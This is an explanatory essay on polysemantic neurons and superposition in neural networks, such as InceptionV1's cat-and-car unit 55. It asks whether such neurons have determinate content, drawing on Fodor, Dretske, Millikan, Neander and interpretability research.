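# Whether polysemantic and superposed features have determinate content

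## What are polysemantic neurons, superposition and representational content?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Such neurons are common in image classifiers and language models. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may encode more properties of its input than it has units by letting the encodings overlap. Both raise a question that philosophers of mind were already asking about brains. If an internal state responds to several different things, does it stand for anything definite, and if so, for what?

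### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is well above zero. Engineers choose the number of neurons, but training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs fit the task. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

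A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each input. Together they form the layer's activation vector, which is a point in activation space, a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. To read the layer along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Reading a single neuron is the special case where that neuron has weight one and all the others have weight zero. A neuron in the next layer computes this kind of sum before it applies its fixed function, so the rest of the network can read a combination of neurons as easily as a single neuron.

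### The neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image-recognition network from the mid-2010s that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, drew attention to unit 55 in the network's layer mixed4e. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to raise a neuron's activation, producing a picture of something that excites the neuron. A single picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to, so the researchers generated several at once and penalised similarity between them. For unit 55, the pictures included cats, foxes and car bodies.

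Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects something cats and cars have in common, because the generated pictures contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

The same method has reached the opposite verdict on other neurons, which is some reason to trust its verdict on unit 55. Unit 143 of the earlier layer mixed4a at first seemed to respond to the tops of dog heads. But the more varied pictures lacked eyes, and the unit also fired for a photograph of a spoon with a dog-fur-like colour and texture, so *Feature Visualization* concluded that it responds mostly to fur texture. Olah and colleagues also describe neurons that puzzled them until they saw that each one responds to fine detail on one side of its window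 and coarse patterns on the other, a useful clue to where an object ends. In both cases, stimuli that seemed unrelated shared one property. Nobody found such a property for unit 55, but the search relied on people looking at pictures, and it could miss a property that people wouldn't recognise.

A neuron that responds to varied things is not necessarily polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a unit that fires for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which the network detects separately and then joins. Olah and colleagues call such a unit multifaceted, and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) draws the same distinction, and adds that connectionist writers raised the possibility of polysemantic neurons around 1981 and that neuroscientists usually speak of "mixed selectivity". In practice, people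 judge whether two things are unrelated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its activation alter the network's behaviour with respect to both. The pictures for unit 55 are evidence about what makes it fire, but not about what the later layers do with the result.

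Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activity. The content is what the vehicle represents, for example that there is a cat. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content.

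Neural network researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the parts of it that do the representing. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but elsewhere they mention "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but sometimes for neurons or directions. Williams advises asking separately what a network represents and which parts of it do the representing. An experiment that answers one question may not answer the other.

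Usage of "feature" has not settled since. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, and so as a vehicle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), another survey from the same autumn, gives each feature a value that depends on the input and, separately, a direction along which the network stores that value. The second convention is clearer, so here a feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "contains a cat", and a feature direction is the direction in activation space that is supposed to encode it.

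Defining a feature is harder, and the choice of definition bears directly on unit 55. Elhage and colleagues consider three. On the first, any function of the input is a feature, so "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", although they feel that cat and car are the real features and combinations of them are mixtures. On the second, only properties that humans understand are features, which excludes any that no human has thought of yet, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They prefer the third, on which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it also makes the content of a neuron in a small network depend on what a larger one would do.

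Anything with representational content can misrepresent. If unit 55 represents cats, it misrepresents a photograph of a car whenever it fires for one, but if it represents "cat or car", the same firing is correct. A list of what makes the neuron fire can't settle which of these it represents, because the list is the same in both cases. In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, a paper on the brain, Hacohen and Vishne report near-complete agreement among theories of representation that a systematic correspondence between a vehicle and some feature of the world is necessary for representation but not sufficient.

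### Superposition, and why polysemantic neurons do not prove it

In the same network, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for wheels low in its window and car windows higher up. The next layer has no dedicated car detector and instead spreads the car signal across several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues introduced the word "superposition" for this and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

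Elhage and colleagues gave "superposition" its current meaning. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions (neurons). A space with *n* axes can hold only *n* perpendicular directions, so any further feature needs a direction that overlaps with others. Overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, reading along an overlapping direction gives a false signal. The interference is manageable because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, and features seldom disturb each other if only a few are active at any time. Whether the individual features can still be recovered depends on several further conditions. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data whose features they had chosen. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in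 large language models as a hypothesis.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons. If a layer of 100 neurons represents 101 features, every feature direction must involve at least one neuron, so at least one neuron must be involved in two features. That neuron may respond only weakly to them, because a direction can be spread thinly over many neurons. The converse is false, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in language models, points out. For example, two neurons can represent two features along orthogonal directions, with each neuron responding to both features. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are no more features than neurons.

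Let *X* be the degree to which an image shows a cat and *Y* the degree to which it shows a car, and let two neurons have the activations

n1 = (X + Y)/2 and n2 = (X − Y)/2.

Hacohen and Vishne use this pair of equations, for two unspecified features, to explain how groups of brain cells can carry information that no single cell carries. Each neuron's activation depends on both features, so an activation of ½ in n1 may come from a cat or from a car, and nobody who sees only n1 can tell which. Someone who sees both neurons can recover both features, because X = n1 + n2 and Y = n1 − n2.

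| Image | X | Y | n1 | n2 | n1 + n2 | n1 − n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat only | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| car only | 0 | 1 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recovery is exact on every input, including the image with both. The cat feature has the direction (½, ½) and the car feature (½, −½). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives ¼ − ¼ = 0, so the directions are perpendicular and there is no interference. Two features occupy two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition. The feature directions merely lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues draw the same picture and conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas overlap between feature directions survives any rotation, which is why they define superposition on the directions. (A ReLU neuron could not take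 the value −½, but adding a constant ½ to n2 repairs the example, and one subtracts it again when reading.)

We should expect this kind of rotation in some parts of a network. If no fixed function acts on a layer's units individually, we can apply any invertible transformation to the layer's activations and undo it in the next set of weights, and the network will compute the same thing as before. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, and they prefer not to call its units neurons. The residual stream, the main channel between the layers of a language model, is of this type.

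Neurons can appear polysemantic for several other reasons. According to Barez and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network may also need to mix quantities as a step in a calculation. For example, it can multiply *x* by *y* using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and a neuron that helps compute the first square will fire when either number is large, although only two quantities are involved. Or the layer may use a dense code, like the binary digits of a catalogue number, in which each unit fires for about half of all items and corresponds to no property of them.

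Finding clean features where the neurons were mixed does not prove superposition either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set, to the early layers of InceptionV1, and found features that cannot be seen by examining neurons one at a time. This is good evidence that individual neurons are often the wrong place to look for features, but weaker evidence for superposition, since Barez and colleagues note that methods of this family can also recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. One would have to know how many features unit 55's layer stores, and along which directions, to say which route produced the unit.

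### Determinate content

A vehicle has determinate content when there is a fact about which of the rival candidates it carries. That content may be a disjunction. Because philosophers often contrast "determinate" with "disjunctive", Hacohen and Vishne speak of "exclusive" content instead. Their example is a neural state that represents "red or moving left". The state is correct when it responds to a green object moving left, so its one definite content is the whole disjunction and not "red".

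A lack of knowledge doesn't show that a neuron lacks determinate content. The varied pictures helped show whether unit 143 represented dog heads or fur, but there may have been a fact about this before anyone made them. With neuron n1, the uncertainty is about the image, since n1's activation alone doesn't reveal whether the image shows a cat or a car. n1 itself could still represent something definite, such as the average of *X* and *Y*, which it follows without error.

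The content of unit 55 would be indeterminate if "cat or car" and some rival interpretation were equally consistent with all the facts about how the unit came about, what makes it fire and what its firing does to later layers. There would then be no fact about which one it represents, and researchers could not settle the question by learning more. Which facts bear on content is disputed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations as possible grounds of content. They also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, independent of what researchers want to explain. If they are right, some questions about content may have no answer until researchers specify what they want to explain.

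For unit 55 the candidates are these:

- It represents cats, and makes a mistake whenever it fires for a car.
- It represents the disjunction "cat or car", and is right both times.
- It represents cats and it also represents cars, as two separate contents of one vehicle, much as one drawing can show a duck and a rabbit.
- It represents a single property for which people have no word, a possibility that Barez and colleagues allow for when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.
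- It represents nothing by itself, because the content belongs to directions or patterns across many neurons, of which unit 55 is one component.

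## Does a neuron that fires for cats and cars represent "cat or car"?

Philosophers faced the choice between answers like "cat" and "cat or car" long before anyone studied the neurons in InceptionV1. In the 1980s, several of them tried to explain how a brain state can be about something in terms of what causes it. Their theories implied that some states were about a disjunction when everyone expected them to be about a single thing, which is now called the disjunction problem.

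### How error disappears

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Because causes are part of the natural world, the theory would explain representation without taking meaning for granted. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) thought that a theory of this kind was the best hope of doing this, but he argued that the existing versions could not account for mistakes.

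The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a case in which cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but a small fox causes it once. We want to say that the belief is about cats and is false this time. But because a fox has also caused it, the belief correlates better with "a cat or a small fox" than with "a cat". If the best correlation determines the content, Joan's belief is about a cat or a small fox, and it is true.

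Suppose researchers run many photographs, each of a single thing, through a network, and one neuron fires on 100 of them, of which 60 show cats, 38 show cars and 2 show foxes.

| If the neuron represents | Correct firings | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| car | 38 | 62 |
| cat | 60 | 40 |
| cat or car | 98 | 2 |
| cat or car or fox | 100 | 0 |

Whenever a firing looks like an error, giving the neuron a longer disjunction as its content removes the error, and a theory that assigns content by best correlation must always choose the longer disjunction. As *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's work, puts it, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." The chapter adds that redescription also removes apparent errors when the neuron stays silent. Suppose four more cats in the set don't make it fire. If it represents "cat", it seems to be wrong about those too,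 but not if it represents only the kind of cat that does make it fire.

The simplest theory also includes causes that don't seem to be part of a representation's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions that LSD, brain tumours and microelectrodes might trigger a person's representation of a dog without being part of what it means. Similarly, a researcher can overwrite an artificial neuron's activation by hand, or adjust random noise until the neuron fires. On the simplest theory, both the overwriting and the noise would belong in the disjunction.

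The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state's content is fixed while the state is being learned. A teacher makes sure that only cats trigger it during the lesson, and any later response to something else is an error. Fodor objected that there is no principled moment at which learning stops, and that the proposal leaves out innate representations. He also objected that it ignores what would have happened if other animals had appeared during the lesson. If a fox triggers the state afterwards, it would have done so during the lesson too, so the lesson set up a correlation with "cat or fox". Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and intentions are among the things the theory is meant to explain.

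The first two objections are weaker for a neural network, because its training usually stops at a definite point and any content it has is learned. The objection about foxes still applies. Even without it, a learning period wouldn't help to separate cats from cars, because InceptionV1's training photographs included both, and no one corrected its unit 55 for responding to either. Training compared the network's final label with the right one and changed the unit's weights only to improve that label.

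In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down to oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die, which looks like misrepresentation. But Dretske saw that this depends on how one describes the function. The internal magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The same doubt arises for a neuron that fires only for cats, since its function might be to indicate cats or the arrangement of pixels that cats usually produce. This uncertainty is separate from the one about cats and cars, because cats and cars reach the neuron by different routes, while the magnetic field and the mud lie on one route to the same state.

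### Two triggers with equal claim

In the traditional puzzle, everyone agrees that Joan's belief is about cats and that she was mistaken about the fox. The question is what makes this so, and a theory on which her belief is about "a cat or a small fox" is wrong. There is no such agreement about a neuron that fires for cats and cars. Anyone who says that it represents cats and misfires on cars has to explain why it doesn't represent cars and misfire on cats. The difference between 60 and 38 doesn't explain this, because those numbers depend on how many cats and cars were in the test set.

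So "cat or car" might be the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* make the related point that the disjunction problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of a dog, and a theory still has to explain why that thought is about dogs and not about the question. Fodor's later solution, published in 1987 and revised in 1990, ranks causes by which depends on which. *Covariance II* explains that this allows for genuinely disjunctive concepts, where neither cause depends on the other.

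That idea also suggests that the 2 foxes and the 38 cars are different kinds of case. The foxes presumably set the neuron off because they look like cats. If further training taught the network to tell foxes from cats, the neuron would stop firing for foxes and keep firing for cats. It would also keep firing for cars, since they don't set it off by looking like cats. If this is right, the firings for foxes are errors of the traditional kind, but it is still unclear how to classify the firings for cars.

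### Four answers

The answers differ in their accuracy conditions, the conditions under which a firing is correct.

| Answer | A firing is correct when | Errors in the 100 firings |
|---|---|---|
| A disjunction | the photograph shows a cat or a car | 2 |
| Several contents, all of them at every firing | each content is judged separately: "cat" by cats, "car" by cars | 100 firings with at least one false content |
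| Several contents, one on each occasion | the photograph shows whichever thing the neuron stands for on that occasion | at least 2 |
| One unnamed property | the photograph has the property | 0 if foxes have it too, otherwise 2 |
| No content | the question does not arise | none |

The best argument for the disjunction is that this neuron alone gives the rest of the network evidence that there is a cat or a car, and nothing more specific. The disjunction also allows for error, since firing for a fox still counts as a mistake. But it needs a rule that includes cars and excludes foxes, and the record of firings doesn't supply one. Some neurons would also need odd disjunctions. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 that one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 fired for lipstick and wild boars, and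 another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

If the neuron has several contents, it would work like the word "bat", which stands for an animal in one sentence and a piece of sports equipment in another. This is a better model than one on which the neuron stands for both things every time, since each of the 100 photographs shows only one thing and every firing would then be at least half false. The best argument for several contents is that the network can usually use other neurons too. In the earlier pair, n1 has the same value for a cat alone as for a car alone, but n2 has different values. One could say that n2 determines what n1 stands for on each occasion, as the rest of a sentence does for "bat", but one could equally say that only the pair stands for anything. The view also requires that one vehicle, here the neuron, can have more than one content, which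 philosophers dispute.

The neuron may also track one property that cats and cars share and that people have no word for. People's vocabulary can make one property look like several. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, so a neuron for blue might seem to a Russian speaker to respond to two colours. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect a change from fine detail to coarse patterns, a property with no everyday name. The statistics of a neuron's firing can't rule out such a property. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out, a neuron that fires for nearly all examples of a feature but also for many other things may be polysemantic, or it may represent something more general. For example, a neuron that seems to detect politicians unreliably may represent politics.

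The variety of the pictures generated for unit 55 is good evidence that the unit doesn't respond to some hidden property that cats and cars share. If it did, the procedure could have strengthened that property directly, without drawing whiskers in one picture and a shiny car front in another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers penalised similarity between the pictures, which produced some of the variety.

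It is also too easy to find some property shared by everything a neuron fires for. The automatic labelling program described in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) tended to fall back on a generic label such as "patterned items" when it was given a polysemantic or uninterpretable neuron. Such a label covers everything the neuron fires for, but also much that it does not fire for. If 1,000 of the photographs showed patterned items and the neuron fired for only 100 photographs, it would have missed at least 900 patterned ones. A serious candidate has to account for the photographs that leave the neuron inactive as well as those that activate it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when the features it combines are statistically independent and do not interact in the process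 that generates the data. Researchers can guarantee this for data they have made up themselves, but not for photographs.

The last answer is that the neuron has no content of its own, much as the upright stroke in "b", "d" and "p" helps to tell letters apart but doesn't stand for a sound. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons to the free choice of coordinates for an activation vector, so no single coordinate has to mean anything. Some older results fit this view. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites work in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, they captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons,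 fewer than 2 per cent. But a neuron that represented a long disjunction would also fail this test, because the explanations were short.

Another argument for this answer comes from Mariano, who points out in *Double Disjunctivitis* that the disjunction problem has a converse. A horse can cause many different states in the same mind, so a causal theorist has to say which of those states represents horses, as well as which of a state's causes it represents. InceptionV1's car signal, spread over several apparent dog detectors, raises the same question. If a dozen units respond to cars, it is not obvious that each represents cars, and the natural alternative is that the whole pattern does. One objection is that InceptionV1 applies its fixed function to each neuron separately, so its neurons are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language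 Models* accepts that such functions somewhat concentrate meaning in single neurons, though not enough to remove polysemantic ones.

### Correlation is not enough

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, used Fodor's problem to criticise a much broader claim about neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow, because they are all approximating the same reality. The evidence comes from kernel alignment, in which researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether two models' similarities match.

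Landau and Keren object that this can show that two systems organise information similarly, but not why a state has one content rather than another, or what would count as an error. The two-neuron example supports their objection. If one network has a neuron for cats and a neuron for cars, and another has n1 and n2 instead, the similarity between any two photographs (the product of their activations, summed over both neurons) is exactly half as large in the second network as in the first. An alignment measure that ignores overall scale would therefore rate the two networks as identical, although only the first has a cat neuron.

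Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between models disappeared, leaving only more modest, local ones. Landau and Keren suggest that this is a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. I would treat the two separately, because better statistics remove an accidental correlation, but no amount of data would remove the 38 cars, since the neuron does respond to them.

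According to Landau and Keren, a strong claim about what a model represents also requires an account of which parts of the model are the vehicles, how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and what causal role they play in the model's processing. They think that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components produce its behaviour, could help provide this account.

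### Evidence that would separate the answers

Olah and colleagues did this kind of work for a different set of neurons in InceptionV1. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and described the seven as a general toolkit. They generated pictures, collected photographs, drew artificial curves, rotated the photographs, worked out from the weights how the neurons are built, looked at how later neurons use them, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. For unit 55 they cite only the generated pictures. They don't report most of the tests that could tell the four answers apart, which may still need to be done.

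Artificial images would be the best way to test whether the neuron represents an unnamed property that cats and cars share. If it does, it should be possible to make images that have the property but contain neither a cat nor a car, and the neuron should fire for them. Its activation should also stay steady as an image changes gradually from a cat into a car. If the neuron represents a disjunction, or has two contents, its activation should drop partway through the change, where the image is no longer a good example of either.

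The incoming weights would show whether the neuron responds to cats and cars through separate inputs. If one group of earlier neurons detects eyes and whiskers and another detects headlights and bodywork, the neuron is much less likely to represent a single property that cats and cars share. It could still represent "cat or car", have two separate contents, or be only one component of a larger pattern.

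The answer then depends largely on whether later layers treat cats and cars alike. InceptionV1 has to give them different labels, so something in the network must tell them apart. But before that, the network may use the neuron for a purpose that doesn't require distinguishing them, such as ruling out landscapes. If later neurons respond the same way whether a cat or a car activated it, "cat or car" (or a property the two share) describes its role well. If they always combine it with other neurons, so that it counts towards "car" when a wheel detector is active and towards "cat" when an ear detector is, it looks more like a word with two meanings or part of a larger pattern.

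An intervention, the kind of causal test Barez and colleagues ask for, could help with that last choice. Researchers could raise the neuron's activation while the network processes a photograph of a beach, for example. If the scores for cats and cars both went up, that would be some evidence that the neuron carries both contents by itself. If the effect varied unpredictably with whatever else was active, it would be more natural to assign the content to the pattern.

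Finally, we can ask whether calling a firing an error helps explain the network's behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost perfectly carries out a computation that involves checking whether two shapes are the same. When the network treats two different shapes as the same and gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them, and this helps explain the label. We can apply the same reasoning to the 100 firings. If the network labels the two foxes as cats, and stops doing so when researchers switch the neuron off, there is good reason to count those firings as errors. If it labels all 38 cars correctly, calling those firings errors explains nothing about its behaviour, and so gives us no reason to prefer "cat" to "cat or car".

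## What do the main theories of content say about such a neuron?

To determine a neuron's content, we need a theory of what content depends on, as well as facts about what makes the neuron fire and what its firing does. Philosophers have proposed several such theories since the 1980s, mostly with animal brains in mind, and these theories lead to different conclusions about the neuron that fired for 60 cats, 38 cars and 2 foxes. In each case, seeing a photograph of a cat counts as seeing a cat, so the candidate contents are cats and cars rather than pictures of them.

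### Fodor: which cause depends on which

Fodor's solution, asymmetric dependence, builds on the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. A fox can make someone think of a dog only because dogs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory as three conditions, under which a state means X:

- It is a law that Xs cause the state.
- Anything else that actually causes the state does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true.
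- The dependence holds at a single time. (Pavlov's dog salivated at the bell only because it had earlier salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean food.)

Suppose the neuron gets its cat signal from earlier neurons that detect whiskers and fur, and its car signal from neurons that detect headlights. If we set the weights from the whisker and fur detectors to zero, the neuron stops firing for both cats and foxes. If we instead add an inhibiting connection from a fox detector, it stops firing for foxes but still fires for cats. Its firing for foxes therefore depends on its firing for cats, but not the reverse, so firing for a fox is an error. Neither change affects its firing for cars. So both "cat" and "car" fail the dependence condition, because the neuron's firing for cats and its firing for cars don't depend on each other.

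"Cat or car" does better if the theory's dependence condition is about the things that cause the state. Every cat and every car falls under "cat or car", and the only other causes, foxes, depend on the cats. But the condition may be about laws, in which case "cat or car" is the content only if the law about cats depends on the law about cats-or-cars. It doesn't, because the law about cats survives if only the cars stop causing the state, whereas the disjunctive law fails as soon as the cats stop.

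The encyclopedia uses the second reading in an objection about jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped one mineral from triggering a state would also stop the other, so neither law depends asymmetrically on the other, and the state can't mean "jadeite", "nephrite" or even "jade". On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron has no content either. The first reading is fairer to Fodor, since he wanted to allow for disjunctive concepts, and on that reading the neuron means "cat or car".

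Adams and Aizawa (1994) raised another objection, which is more damaging for artificial networks. Microelectrodes could presumably trigger a brain state that means "dog" whether or not dogs could, and overwriting an artificial neuron's activation could trigger its state in the same way. The dependence condition covers whatever actually causes the state, so a perfect cat neuron would lose its content the first time someone did this. Fodor could restrict the condition to causes that arrive through the network's input, but he would have to justify the restriction without assuming in advance which causes matter to content.

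### Dretske: what learning recruits a state to indicate

Teleological theories, often called teleosemantics, base content on function. On the usual account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so a thing can fail to perform its function. Misrepresentation would be a failure of this kind.

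In Dretske's 1988 version, an internal state acquires its function through learning. The state happens to correlate with something in the environment, and when rewards connect it to behaviour because of that correlation, it gains the function of indicating that thing. For example, an animal might learn to reach left or right for a peanut by relying on a state that correlates with the peanut's position.

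Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske faces a dilemma over how strong the correlation must be. Suppose the neuron fired on cats, cars and foxes in the same proportions during training as on the 100 photographs. If indication requires a perfect correlation, only "cat or car or fox" qualifies, and no firing during training can be an error. If indication requires less than a perfect correlation, "cat", "car" and "cat or car" all qualify, and learning doesn't determine which of them is the content. Buckner's own example is a state in a bird's brain that indicates "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" to different degrees. Reward learning is sensitive only to the degree of correlation, and each of these has some correlation with the reward.

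Buckner proposes to look forward instead. On his view, a representation's content is whatever it reliably tends to track better as the learning system corrects its prediction errors. Buckner means this for whole animals, but it can also be tried on the neuron. Further training would presumably remove the firings for foxes but not those for cats or cars. The firings for foxes would then count as errors, but the theory would not determine whether the neuron represents cats or cars.

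### Millikan and Neander: the frog's two contents

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both base content on selection, but Millikan focuses on how a representation is used and Neander on how it is produced. Their standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies.

For Millikan, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, which in the frog are the visual system and the system that catches prey. Its content is the condition that had to hold for earlier consumers to do their job in the way that explains why frogs still have them. Catching prey helped frogs because it fed them, so the frog's state represents food. For Neander, the content is what the producer was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so they can't have been selected to respond to it, and the state represents something small, dark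 and moving. If a frog snaps at a moving, inedible pellet, it has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

Millikan's and Neander's theories disagree in the same way about the foxes. The neuron's producer is the set of earlier layers, and its consumer is whatever later layers help to choose the label. When the neuron fired for a fox and the network answered "cat", the answer was wrong, so foxes don't help to explain the consumer's past successes. On Millikan's theory, the fox firings are therefore errors. On Neander's theory, the neuron responded to the fox as it should, because the earlier layers respond to whiskers, fur and pointed ears, which foxes have. Its content is then closer to "something with whiskers and fur" than to "cat".

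If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, a consumer-based theorist has to explain two kinds of past success, some due to a cat being present and others to a car. Millikan requires a rule that maps each representation in a family to a condition in the world, and the neuron's content depends on what counts as the representation. In one of her examples, a beaver splashes its tail to warn other beavers. The splash means danger here and now, and the full sign is the splash together with its time and place. Similarly, if later layers always read the neuron together with ear detectors and wheel detectors, the sign that maps to cats is the combination. If they respond to the neuron alone, "cat or car" is the obvious condition that covers both kinds of success.

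Neander's theory has a clause for cases where selection favoured the same response to several things, and it ranks those things as candidates for the content. Selection favoured the frog's response to patterns of light because that was a means of responding to the object that reflected them, so the object is the content. The clause doesn't help with the neuron, since responding to cars isn't a means of responding to cats. A producer-based theorist has to ask separately whether training selected the response to cats, the response to cars, or both.

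### What gradient descent selects

Training by gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are on average over a batch of photographs. Nothing reproduces or dies in this process, but it may still count as selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Justin Garson that keeping some variants and losing others is enough for selection, even without copying. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, similarly describes training as replacing weights that tend to produce incorrect behaviour and stabilising those that produce correct behaviour.

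Gradient descent rewards a change in a weight for its total effect on the loss, but we can break that total down. Because the loss is an average over photographs, the gradient for any weight *w* is an average too:

∂L/∂w = (1/N) × (∂L₁/∂w + ∂L₂/∂w + … + ∂L_N/∂w)

A photograph contributes to the gradient of an incoming weight only if the earlier neuron that feeds it was active. The weight from a whisker detector therefore gets its gradient mainly from photographs of cats, and the weight from a headlight detector mainly from photographs of cars. If the two signals do arrive through separate inputs, training selected the response to cats because it helped with cats, and likewise for cars. It did not matter on any photograph that the thing was a cat-or-car. This is a reason to assign the neuron two contents instead of a disjunctive one.

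The outgoing weights are different, because cats and cars affect the same weight. Take a single weight from the neuron to the network's score for "cat". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the neuron's activation is 1 on the 100 photographs and 0 on all others, and that the network has no other evidence about what the 100 show. It then gives the same probability *p* to "cat" on all of them. With the usual loss for classification, each cat contributes p − 1 to the gradient and each other photograph contributes p, so the sum is

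60(p − 1) + 40p = 100p − 60.

At p = 0.5 the sum is −10, so training raises the weight until p = 0.6. We would expect this if the firing meant "cat or car" and the network had also learned how common each one is, but also if the firing meant "cat" and were wrong 40 per cent of the time. The outgoing weight therefore gives no reason to prefer either interpretation. In a real network other neurons also supply evidence, so the weight would settle somewhere else, but it would still reflect the combined effect of cats, cars and foxes.

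### Neurons that features share by chance

The argument so far assumes that the response to cars was useful, but it may have begun as an accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) explains how features can come to share neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature happens to correlate with some neurons more than with others. If one neuron starts as the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, training may strengthen both connections, and the neuron may still be the best match for both at the end.

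Coincidences of this kind should be fairly common. If 100 features each picked one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share one. Whether the sharing lasts depends on the learning algorithm and the data. Shi and colleagues explain that noise, or a penalty on activity that favours sparse activations, can preserve it. Sharing also harms a network's performance less if the two features rarely appear in the same input, so cats and cars are more likely to keep sharing a neuron if few photographs show both.

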